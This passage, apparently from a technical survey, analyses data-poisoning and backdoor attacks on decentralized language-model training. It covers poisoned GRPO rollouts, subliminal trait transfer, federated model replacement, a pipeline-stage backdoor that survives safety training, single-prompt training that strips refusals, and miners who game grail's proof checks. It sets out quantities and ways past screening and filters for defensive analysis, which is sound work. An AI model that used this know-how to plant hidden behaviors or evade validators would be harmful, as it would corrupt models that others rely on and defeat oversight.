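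Such a worker would have few opportunities to submit poisoned rollouts. Suppose 1% of prompts contain the chosen feature and the worker supplies a quarter of the rollouts. In a step like INTELLECT-2's, with 4,096 rollouts, about ten would be poisoned. The backdoor experiment with 200 prompts used eight rollouts per prompt and five passes through the data, or 8,000 rollouts. At ten per step, the worker would need about 800 steps to submit that many. A more common feature would speed this up but make the behavior easier to notice.

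The behavior must also fit inside a correct answer. A correct answer can include a phrase or an unwanted library import, but a solution to a mathematics problem can't demonstrate compliance with a harmful request, because the problem doesn't contain one. The worker could append harmful text to a correct solution, but a judge model or a check for implausible tokens would probably catch it. Even if the text escaped detection, the policy might learn to write it only after solving a problem, which would not make it comply with harmful requests elsewhere.

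A worker that hosts the policy's tools can also put the trigger in a tool's output. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack in *Malice in Agentland*, using agents that handle retail customers' requests. They hid instructions in a tool's output, which led a strong "teacher" agent to leak a customer's details while doing its job. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on 4,000 of the teacher's transcripts, 200 of them poisoned. The hidden instructions made the smaller model leak data in 17% of tests before this training and 100% after it. The experiment trained the model by imitation, so it does not show how fast the behavior would spread under GRPO. However, a leak that does not interfere with the task would not lower an outcome-based reward.

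### How little data is enough

The amount of poisoned data needed varies a lot from task to task. In the retail tests, Boisvert and colleagues also inserted poisoned transcripts directly into the fine-tuning data. With 40 of them in a set of about 4,000, the attack never worked. With 80 it worked 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. On a web-browsing task with 45,000 training samples, they needed 225 poisoned samples to get any successes, and with 454 the attack worked 99% of the time.

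A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter more than their share of the data. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

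Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. It still worked occasionally in a 4-billion-parameter model when only 0.0005% of the data, about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. At a given poisoning rate, larger models were more vulnerable. In the 200-prompt attack, by contrast, the success rate was lowest in the largest of the three Qwen models.

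Reinforcement learning on a single prompt can have large effects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on just one problem in each run. One run raised its MATH500 test score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Almost all the other problems they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. One of these was an algebra problem whose stored answer was slightly wrong (12.8, when the exact value rounds to 12.7).

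A single prompt can also undo safety training. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on one mildly harmful request. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of harmful responses on a test with 44 categories rose from 13% to 93%. Most categories had little to do with the training prompt, so the training seems to have weakened a general tendency to refuse. Naihao Deng and colleagues reported in June 2026 that GRPO on one example can also make a model biased.

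These experiments overstate what a minority worker could do, because one party controlled every update. Wang and colleagues copied the chosen problem 128 times to fill each batch and generated eight rollouts per copy, so the model trained on 1,024 answers to the same question at every step. In the two runs they examined most closely, overfitting began only after about 1,400 and 1,800 steps, or more than 1.4 million rollouts. In INTELLECT-2, by contrast, one prompt supplies 16 of the 4,096 rollouts in a step, about 0.4%, and the next step draws new prompts.

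The one-problem runs also mainly brought out abilities the model already had. Before training, it could usually do every part of the algebra problem except the last calculation, a cube root. Some of the improvement on other tests came from learning to format answers correctly. When the researchers removed the reward and trained the model only to give more varied output, its score still rose by 27 points. A worker would find it harder to teach a behavior that the policy seldom shows.

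In the safety experiment, the attacker also chose the reward. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give high scores to harmful, detailed responses, tuned the training settings for each family of models, and stopped when the reward indicated success. A worker can do none of this if other parties recompute its scores. Still, the two studies show that an attack can succeed even when the poisoned data has little variety, so a network should count how often the same prompt or pattern enters training, not just how many distinct prompts look suspicious.

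### Backdoors after further training

A final round of honest training may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues ran GRPO on a poisoned retail agent, using 200 clean tasks and a reward of 1 for completing a task. The agent's task performance improved, but the backdoor remained.

| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
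| After one pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

GRPO can only discourage behavior that appears in the rollouts. None of the clean tasks contained the trigger, so nothing prompted the agent to leak data during training, and there were no leaks to penalize. Adding the trigger to some tasks would not necessarily have helped, because an agent can leak data and still complete the task. The reward would also have to penalize the leak itself.

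The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training survived even more training on clean data. The triggers were ordinary file paths containing a company's name, and paths that were not in the poisoned text also worked. For each prompt, they gave the 4-billion-parameter agent 32 tries and counted the attack as successful if any of them ran the malicious command. The success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after GRPO. A weak backdoor that worked on only 8% of independent tries would score 93% on this measure, although an agent that runs all day also gets many tries.

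Clean training can even make a dormant backdoor usable. The attack seldom worked before fine-tuning because the model had not learned the format of a conversation with a user. Once fine-tuning taught it the format, the backdoor became active. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair the damage from poisoned fine-tuning to their agents' coding ability, while keeping the backdoor.

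In all three studies, the attackers planted the backdoor before reinforcement learning began. The results are good evidence that clean reinforcement learning won't remove such a backdoor, but weaker evidence of how long a backdoor would last if it came from a few poisoned rollouts during reinforcement learning.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor either. The poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models in the pre-training study scored 58.5% and 58.3% on general benchmarks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with harmful behavior that nobody had tied to a secret trigger. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code, and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior, gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard test questions. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

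### Screening the data

Checking the training data for harmful content helps only if the content looks harmful on its own. Boisvert and colleagues ran their directly poisoned data through four models designed to detect unsafe content. On the retail data, the most sensitive model caught 7.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customers' addresses and card numbers triggered it. Screening worked better when the data itself contained the hidden instructions. One detector caught 69.3% of those examples on the web task with no false alarms, but it would still have missed more than the 225 poisoned examples needed for the attack to start working.

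Text that passes a keyword filter can still bias a model. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that models learned stereotypes about race and poverty from text with no demographic keywords.

A more thorough validator could train a small test model on each contributor's data and check whether it misbehaves, but this test could miss a backdoor that appears only when the data is combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular first name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other names without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts with the chosen name and to none of the others.

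Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. With 30,000 examples in total, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model that uses the same kind of contrast as the log-odds example above. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with German. Say the task is a feature of strength 3 with weight a, and the name is a feature of strength 1 with weight b. Fitting the poisoned examples requires

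3a + b = 1

and the solution with the smallest weights is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task gets nearly all the credit, so a different kind of question that mentions the name gets a score of only 0.1. Clean examples of the task without the name add the condition 3a = 0. The weight a then falls to 0, b rises to 1, and the name alone is enough.

The effect also appeared with harmful behavior but was smaller. In the poisoned examples, a model cheated on tasks under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean, but the rate under an ordinary instruction hardly changed. Unrelated clean data did not produce a backdoor, and even with plenty of matching clean data, the attacker needed a minimum number of poisoned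 examples.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and an image classifier, and the effect may differ in GRPO. But in an open network, honest workers would supply the contrast by answering the same kinds of problems without the unwanted behavior. A validator that trained a test model on a suspect's rollouts alone could miss a backdoor that would appear in the full mixture. A safer test would train one model on those rollouts mixed with honest ones and compare it with a model trained only on the honest ones, though doing this for every worker would take a lot of compute.

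### Subliminal learning

The German lists are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the usual experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student then also tends to name the owl as its favorite animal.

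The effect normally requires a teacher and student that started from the same model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that, in this case, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generated moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. Most open networks meet the requirement of a shared starting model because every worker receives the policy's weights. A worker could fine-tune its copy to have some trait, use it to generate correct answers, and then compute the required fingerprints with the official copy.

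Backdoors can spread in this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the text. A version that used text alone needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Rollouts contain only the chosen tokens, so a worker submitting them would be closer to the text-only case.

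GRPO would probably weaken the effect further, because a rollout with a negative advantage moves the policy away from the model that generated it. As with an inserted phrase, the worker could avoid this by using the altered model only for correct answers.

Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a dispute over low-rank fine-tuning, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In one study, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model, which they took as a sign that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning. Others see the same dependence as a clue to how subliminal learning works.

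*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested subliminal learning under GRPO, but with a different channel. The student wrote all its own text, in lists of invented words or numbers. A judge model that had been given a favorite animal scored each list by how likely the judge itself would be to write it. The study compared students whose judges liked different animals, using models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It ran 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students wrote too few valid lists.

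In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved measurably toward its judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. Even with the full reward, the effect was small. In a typical case, the relative probability of naming one animal over the other differed by about 7% between the two students, and the animals they named seldom changed. With judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive text, the trait reached the students' answers in four of 12 combinations.

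When a fixed rule does all the scoring, a verifiable reward can't pass on a preference for a particular animal. A worker could partly restore this influence by selecting which rollouts to submit. It could score its genuine samples with an altered copy of the policy and submit those to which the copy assigned the highest probability, which would add the copy's preferences to the reward. The influence would probably be weaker than in the experiment, where the judge's score was the whole reward for valid text.

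Adding a judge model to catch unwanted text also reopens the channel. The choice of judge seems to matter, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family or with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges. A network that needs a judge could therefore reduce this risk by building it from a different starting model than the policy's.

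## Submitting trajectories compared with submitting gradients

In the attacks described so far, participants submit text, and the trainer's software uses it to compute a change to the model. In federated learning, an older form of shared training, participants compute the change themselves. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the difference in the weights, and a server averages these differences to update the shared model. This lets phones help train a model without uploading their owners' messages, but it also lets a dishonest participant send any numbers at all.

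### Replacing a model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how much a single participant can do with this freedom. The server updates the model by the rule

new model = old model + (η / n) · (sum of the updates)

where n is the number of participants and η is the server's step size. Suppose the attacker has trained a model X that performs its ordinary task well but contains a backdoor. To install X, the attacker sends

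(n / η) · (X − old model)

and the server's own averaging shrinks this to exactly the change the attacker wants. With 100 participants and a step size of 1, the attacker multiplies its update by 100. If a weight stands at 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.5, it sends +50 instead of +0.5. Honest updates interfere little late in training, when they point in different directions and mostly cancel out.

The experiments used an image classifier with 100 participants and a next-word predictor trained on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users. A single submission raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task, though the backdoor gradually faded afterward. An attacker that poisoned only its training data could not plant the backdoor in one round.

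Data poisoning also required far more participants than model replacement when the attack continued over many rounds. On the image task, an attacker using model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as one poisoning the data of 20%. On the word task, model replacement needed only eight dishonest participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. For data poisoning, the paper gives the number as 400 in one place, which is 50 times as many, and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

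A server can cap the size of each update, which limits how far an attacker can scale one up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the attack still worked under a cap if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's participants, and that caps low enough to stop it made the model much less accurate. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

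### Limits on a single rollout

A rollout worker submits trajectories, so it cannot send an arbitrary gradient value such as +50. The trainer computes the update with its own copy of the model, as a weighted sum of token gradients. The worker only chooses the tokens and influences their advantage by answering correctly or incorrectly.

The advantage has a ceiling. In a group of G rollouts, GRPO scales the advantages so that they add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one rollout has advantage A, the others must add up to −A, so their squares add up to at least A² / (G − 1). Therefore

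A² + A² / (G − 1) ≤ G, which gives A ≤ √(G − 1)

For a group of 16, the limit on a rollout's advantage is 3.87, even if the rewards are false. If a worker reported a reward of one million for one rollout and the other 15 scored 0, that rollout's advantage would still be 3.87. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it would pass on almost the full reward and needs a separate limit on rewards.

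Averaging over the batch further reduces the influence of each rollout. INTELLECT-2 used 512 rollouts in each optimizer step. If all count equally, each rollout's gradient has a weight of at most 3.87 / 512, or about 0.8%. A federated attacker can cancel the server's averaging by sending a larger update, but a rollout worker can only submit more rollouts, and the network can limit how many it accepts. Clipping can also reduce a rollout's influence when the trainer takes several steps on the same batch.

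These limits apply to the weight on a rollout's gradient, but the size of the gradient can also vary. At any position, the gradient with respect to the logits has a length of at most √2, but the resulting change in the model's parameters also depends on the network. Text that is unlikely under the policy usually produces larger gradients than likely text.

The worker also has less choice over the direction of the update. If the 512 responses average 10,000 tokens, they supply about 5 million token gradients. A model with 32 billion parameters has more than 6,000 times as many weights, so combining these gradients cannot produce most update directions. The worker also can't weight each token freely, because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage.

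### What text can still do

An attacker who wants the policy to learn a particular behavior rarely needs to submit an arbitrary gradient. Training on a text that shows the behavior pushes the policy toward it, so the attacker can write the text and let the trainer compute the gradient. If the network publishes the policy's weights, the attacker can also compute the gradients of several drafts and submit the draft with the strongest effect.

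The small effects of submitted trajectories add up over many steps. In the phrase attack by Blagoev and colleagues, with one worker in four malicious, it took about 40 iterations, or 3,840 rollouts, for the phrase to appear in nearly all the honest models' answers. Model replacement needs only one submission, but a worker that stays in a rollout network can keep reinforcing the behavior at every step.

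Poisoned data would probably be more effective in a rollout network than it was in the federated experiments. In those experiments, honest participants trained their own copies of the model for two full passes over clean data between rounds of averaging, and the averaging diluted the attacker's copy. In a rollout network, poisoned and honest text enter the same batch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that simple data poisoning immediately breaks systems that apply each participant's gradient directly to the shared model.

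Poisoned rollouts also give filters less to detect. Many defenses for federated learning compare the participants' updates and discard those that are unusually large or far from the rest. But a poisoned rollout consists mostly of an ordinary correct answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the policy gives the honest ones an average probability of 0.8. The push on a chosen token's logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so five very unlikely inserted tokens account for

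5 / (5 + 195 × 0.2) = 11%

of the total push on chosen tokens. A single false digit accounts for about 2.5%.

Poisoned data is easier to spot when it is meant to ruin a model's accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicts that such data will produce large gradients that point against the clean ones. A worker that keeps its answers correct has no reason to oppose the honest gradient. The trainer does have one advantage over a federated server, because it can read the text. Token-rank checks and judge models need this access, and federated learning usually rules them out because participants' data is private.

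### When data can imitate a gradient

The limits on rollouts would offer little protection if a worker could find text that produced any gradient it wanted. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that fabricated data can match a gradient attack in some simpler systems. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave arbitrarily.)

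They studied a form of federated learning in which each user n has a local model θₙ and all users share a global model ρ. In the basic version, training minimizes

sum over users of [loss of θₙ on user n's data + λ · (distance between ρ and θₙ)²]

where λ sets how strongly the models pull on each other. Their theorem covers gradient attacks whose gradients settle down to a limit. If such an attack can bring the global model to a chosen target, then a fabricated data set can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

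In the proof, the attacker shifts the global model by changing its own local model. Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the global model to be 1. The best global model is the average of the ten local ones, so the attacker needs a local model of 10. It gets one by labeling enough examples as a model of 10 would label them. An attacker in ordinary federated learning scales its update in the same way, multiplying it by the number of participants.

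In linear regression, the attack needs only one extreme data point. On handwritten digit recognition, Farhadkhani and colleagues succeeded with 2,000 fabricated examples against 60,000 honest ones. The gradient version of the attack failed when they replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, which limits each user's influence on the global model.

The theorem assumes that each user's loss is convex, so it has no separate minima where training could settle. It also assumes that a user who supplies enough honest data will always recover the model that generated it. Language models meet neither condition. Their losses are not convex, and no amount of data can single out one set of weights, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged.

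Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this problem for deep networks and apply their result only to training a final layer while the other layers stay fixed. Even then, the attacker must be able to create an input with any internal representation it chooses. GRPO is further from their setting because workers have no local models, and a worker cannot choose a text's reward if others recompute the score.

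By the same equivalence, known limits on defenses also apply in their setting. No algorithm can guarantee a global model close to the honest average if at least half the users are dishonest. With a quarter dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee an error below one third of the largest disagreement between honest users. This second limit matters most where honest users want different things. It would matter less in a network where everyone samples from the same policy and uses the same reward, even if the theorem applied there.

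### Turning malicious gradients into images

No proof exists for deep networks, so researchers have tested the question by experiment. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, altered a small part of an image data set so that its gradients resembled those of a malicious goal. Networks trained on the data then misclassified a chosen picture. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker more power by letting it create new poisoned images at every training step.

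The attacker knows the current weights and the training method, and has its own sample of similar data. It calculates a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of its images to bring their gradient as close as possible to the harmful one. The attacker aims to make the classifier useless, not to plant a behavior.

When a small network was trained with ordinary gradient descent, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch ruined three of four runs. With Adam, which rescales the updates, the same share lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3–66.4%. With 20% poisoned images, the best accuracy stayed above 61%, but the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of four. An attacker who could send gradients directly reduced accuracy to chance with a 1% share, even against Adam.

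Filtering helped against some attacks but not all. Bouaziz and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients closest to one another. At a 5% share, it rejected nearly all the poisoned images from two attacks. It accepted 91% of those from a third attack, which imitates the natural spread of honest gradients, and that attack drastically reduced accuracy.

A worker in an open network has much of this attacker's knowledge and access. It may receive the policy's weights, can submit new rollouts at every step, and can sample from the policy to estimate what honest workers will send. But because tokens are discrete, it cannot adjust text by tiny amounts the way the attacker adjusts pixels. Its text must also earn a reward and pass the network's checks, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that their attack weakened as they narrowed the range of images allowed. Language-model training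 also normally uses Adam or a similar optimizer, so the collapse under ordinary gradient descent is weak evidence of what a rollout worker could do.

### Federated reinforcement learning

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent collects its own rollouts, uses them to compute a change to the policy, and sends only that change. An attacker can therefore manipulate either the rollouts or the calculation.

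In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) studied an attacker that trained its agent as usual, but on altered rewards. It shifted the rewards the agent recorded, up to a fixed limit, in the direction that most reduced the agent's performance. One such agent could poison a group of three or four on several simulated control tasks, while random changes to the rewards did much less harm. They also proved that the attack lowers the group's performance under certain conditions, but the guaranteed drop shrinks as the number of agents grows. A rollout network blocks this attack if other parties recompute the rewards.

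Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that send false gradients. The server in their main test used FedPG-BR, a defense that accepts only updates whose size and direction are close to the median. The server then combines the average of the accepted updates with an update computed from its own rollouts. Earlier attacks were designed to move the average update as far as possible. Fang and colleagues instead turned its direction as far as possible, then sized the false gradients to do the most damage after filtering.

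With nine dishonest agents among 30, the reward on a pole-balancing task fell from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attackers could see only their own updates. The attack depends on setting the angle of the gradient precisely, which a rollout worker cannot do when the trainer computes the gradient.

Bad data alone could also defeat a filter. In another test, the dishonest agents acted at random but otherwise followed the procedure. The server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values for each weight before averaging. The final reward was 152.7, compared with 1,000 without an attack. The same attack would probably do less damage in GRPO, since random text earns no reward and training pushes the policy away from it.

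As a defense, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into five groups, train a separate policy in each, and let the policies vote on every action. This restored the reward from 101.4 to 500. They prove that a limited number of dishonest agents cannot change the vote, but with five groups that limit is at most two. The experiment had nine, so the proof does not explain the result. For language models, the method would take a lot of compute, because a network would have to train and run five policies. Each policy would also learn from only a fifth of the contributors.

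### A backdoor from one stage of a pipeline

Some networks divide the model itself among machines. In pipeline training, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the machine holding the next stage. A machine in the middle handles only the model's internal numbers, so it doesn't receive the prompt or the response as text.

The first attacks on such systems were crude. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), a malicious stage reverses the sign of its output or sends random noise during the backward pass, when the stages exchange the information needed to compute gradients. This damages the whole model, so a rise in the training loss can reveal the attack.

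Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a targeted backdoor instead. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. Before the shared training began, the attacker trained only that stage in a public copy of the model, so that the model would answer harmful requests if they contained a trigger word and refuse them otherwise. The difference between the trained and original weights gave the attacker a direction in which to move its stage's weights.

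The other machines then trained the model on conversations about finance, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Every 25 iterations, the attacker added a tenth of the stored difference to its own layers. The validation loss hardly changed. The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20% after the same training without an attack.

The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests after a final round of safety training, but that training erased it when the attacker added the whole difference at the start. The backdoor added gradually may have lasted because the rest of the model had time to adapt to it, but Ersoy and colleagues did not test this. They expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, but did not test that either. The attacker has to know the starting model and which layers the attacker will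 hold, or else prepare a separate difference for each possible stage.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes a defense that checks the numbers passed between stages to catch workers that disrupt training with corrupted signals. The paper demonstrates it in a training run across 128 machines in different places. A slow backdoor could be harder to catch, because the attacker's layers compute their outputs correctly from weights that have changed only slightly.

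Unlike a rollout worker, the stage holder can write to the weights directly. It doesn't have to find text that would produce the change, and no reward check applies to what it does. However, it controls only its own layers, so its access is narrower than a federated participant's. The table compares these contributors. Its results come from very different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by strength, and only the first and last rows involve large language models.

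| Contributor | What it can change | What limits it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout worker | The text it submits and which rollouts it withholds | Reward checks, an advantage of at most √(G − 1), and its share of the batch | Blagoev and colleagues: one worker in four spread a phrase to nearly all honest rollouts |
| Supplier of training images | The images and labels in its share of each batch | The image format and the optimizer | Bouaziz and colleagues: a 1% share ruined three of four runs with ordinary gradient descent, but not with Adam |
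| Federated participant | Every number in its update | Only the caps and filters that the server adds | Bagdasaryan and colleagues: one submission planted a backdoor with almost 100% accuracy |
| Federated reinforcement-learning agent | Its rollouts, rewards and gradient | The server's filters, which do not see its rollouts | Fang and colleagues: nine agents in 30 cut the reward from 500 to 101.4 |
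| Holder of a pipeline stage | The weights and outputs of its own layers | Its share of the layers, and later training | Ersoy and colleagues: 94% success with the trigger, and over 60% after safety training |

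## How paid contributors game reward rules

A miner in a token-paid network usually wants tokens and has no reason to care what the policy learns. The miner's submissions can still bias the policy if the text that pays best differs from what the policy would have written. The best-documented case is grail, which trained a language model on Bittensor using rollouts from paid strangers.

### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

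Bittensor, which Jacob Steeves co-founded in 2019 according to Fortune (2025), had 128 subnets by May 2026, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. Each subnet's owner writes the rules, miners do the work, validators score it, and the blockchain issues tokens based on the scores. Miners get 41% of the tokens, validators 41% and the owner 18%, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025).

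A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it or its backers have deposited. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the chain collects the validators' scores, finds the stake-weighted median for each miner, and lowers any score above the median to that level. Suppose validators with 25%, 40% and 35% of the stake give a miner 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Counting down from the highest score, the running total of stake passes half at 0.5, so 0.5 is the median and the chain lowers the 0.9 to 0.5. This reduces the miner's stake-weighted total from 0.565 to 0.465.

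A validator with a quarter of the stake can therefore do little for a miner it favors, but validators who together hold more than half can set any score. In over half of the subnets that Lui and Sun studied, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Their data end in February 2025, just before a major change to the payment system. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company.

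Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay tracked their own stake more closely than their performance, and concluded that stake drives earnings. But *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Bittensor's early developer Opentensor, gives a payment formula that does not include a miner's own stake. Earnings may instead drive stake, if successful miners kept more of the tokens they earned.

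Since November 2025, a subnet has received more tokens to pay out when investors deposit stake in it and fewer when they withdraw it. Miners who sell their earnings cause outflows, so a subnet's owner can gain by "burning" (destroying) the miners' pay. Gaspar reports that 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' pay on April 16, 2026.

### One window in grail

Grail divided time into windows of 30 blocks, about six minutes each. In window 10, for example, miners would download the weights the trainer published at the end of window 9, answer their assigned prompts, and upload the rollouts with proofs. In window 11, validators would check some of those rollouts while the trainer used them to update the policy and the miners generated the next batch.

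To save computing power, validators check only a small sample of miners and rollouts, and sometimes only certain tokens within a rollout. The chance of checking an altered rollout depends heavily on the sample size, which Templar Research does not give. If a miner altered 1% of 7,000 rollouts, a random sample of 20 would include an altered one about 18% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 63% of the time.

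The main proof is a fingerprint of the model's internal activations. At each token, the miner takes the 32 largest activations, rounds each to a whole number from −15 to 15, multiplies them by shared random numbers between −127 and 127, and adds up the results. The validator recomputes the sum at 16 positions and allows a small difference because rounding varies across hardware.

Templar Research calculates that a random guess would match one sum 0.16% of the time and all 16 about once in 2¹⁴⁸ attempts. The calculation assumes that every possible sum is equally likely, but these sums cluster around zero. Even if guessing zero worked 5% of the time at each position, all 16 guesses would succeed less than once in 10²⁰ attempts. A miner who wants to cheat is therefore better off computing a genuine proof for text that the policy did not write.

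### Payment to the fourth power

Grail scores a miner by its share of all valid rollouts in the window, raised to the fourth power:

score = (miner's valid rollouts / all valid rollouts)⁴

Each miner's share of the pay is its score divided by the sum of all scores. If three miners submit 50%, 25% and 25% of the rollouts, their scores are 0.0625, 0.0039 and 0.0039, so they earn about 89%, 6% and 6% of the pay.

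Templar Research wanted miners to get faster, not to split their work among many identities. If a miner divides its rollouts equally between two identities, each gets one sixteenth of the original score, so together they get one eighth. How much pay the miner loses also depends on the other miners, as the table shows.

| Change from the 50–25–25 example | New shares of rollouts | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
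| The largest miner splits in two | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Its pay falls from 89% to 50% |
| A smaller miner splits in two | 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5 | Its pay falls from 5.6% to 0.7% |
| The two smaller miners merge | 50, 50 | Their combined pay rises from 11% to 50% |

The rule discourages splitting, but for the same reason it encourages miners to merge. That makes it a poor fit for a network that is safe only if no single contributor supplies much of the training data.

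The default software on one A100 processor produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the top miner produced more than 7,000. Templar Research presents this gap as a success of the payment rule, since the top miner had probably combined many processors and written faster software. But under that rule, a miner who produces 55 times as many rollouts gets about nine million times the score. If 100 miners ran the default setup alongside the top miner, they would supply 65% of the rollouts and earn about 0.001% of the pay. Most of them would presumably leave, which would increase the top miner's share of the data.

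Templar Research does not report how much of the training data each miner supplied. Its training curves cover 16 answers to each of about 440 prompts per window, or roughly 7,040 rollouts, which is about what the top miner could produce alone. In most of the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, the attackers supplied only 25% of the rollouts. Grail also assigns prompts to individual miners, so each miner probably writes whole groups of answers, as in vertical sharing. If the top miner did supply most of the data, even an honest mistake in its sampling software could shift the policy.

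### Answers that leaked into their own openings

Early in grail's deployment, Templar Research discovered two ways miners could pass the activation check with text that the policy had not generated. In one, miners generated the answer with a smaller, cheaper model, then ran the finished text through the correct model to get the proof. In the other, they altered the opening of an answer to leak the solution.

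The rest of an altered answer could be a real continuation by the policy, with real activations and log-probabilities. Templar Research reports that answer length fell sharply, because a model that already has the solution does not need to work it out.

The motive was probably speed, although Templar Research does not say so. Grail pays for valid rollouts, and none of the checks it lists requires a correct answer. If answers half as long let a small miner submit twice as many, its raw score rises 16-fold. The solutions would have been easy to find because the prompts came from MATH, a public set of competition problems with worked answers.

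This could harm training even if the miners did not want a worse model. Suppose a group contains some rollouts with leaked solutions and some honest attempts that failed. The leaked rollouts get positive advantages, so the policy learns to begin with an answer and skip the reasoning. On a new problem with no solution supplied, the policy can only guess. Grail's filter would have made this worse because it favored groups with a high reward per token. Groups in which every rollout contained the solution would have done no harm, because identical rewards produce no update.

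This is the clearest known case of paid contributors distorting a shared policy's training data for profit, but its effect on the policy is uncertain. Templar Research does not report how many rollouts the miners altered, how long the practice lasted, or how the policy behaved on problems without leaked solutions.

Templar Research responded by adding the plausibility check described earlier, which tests for too many tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability, both in the whole answer and near its start. It also tried several other statistics, such as the skewness of the probabilities, but most varied too much between prompts and models to be useful.

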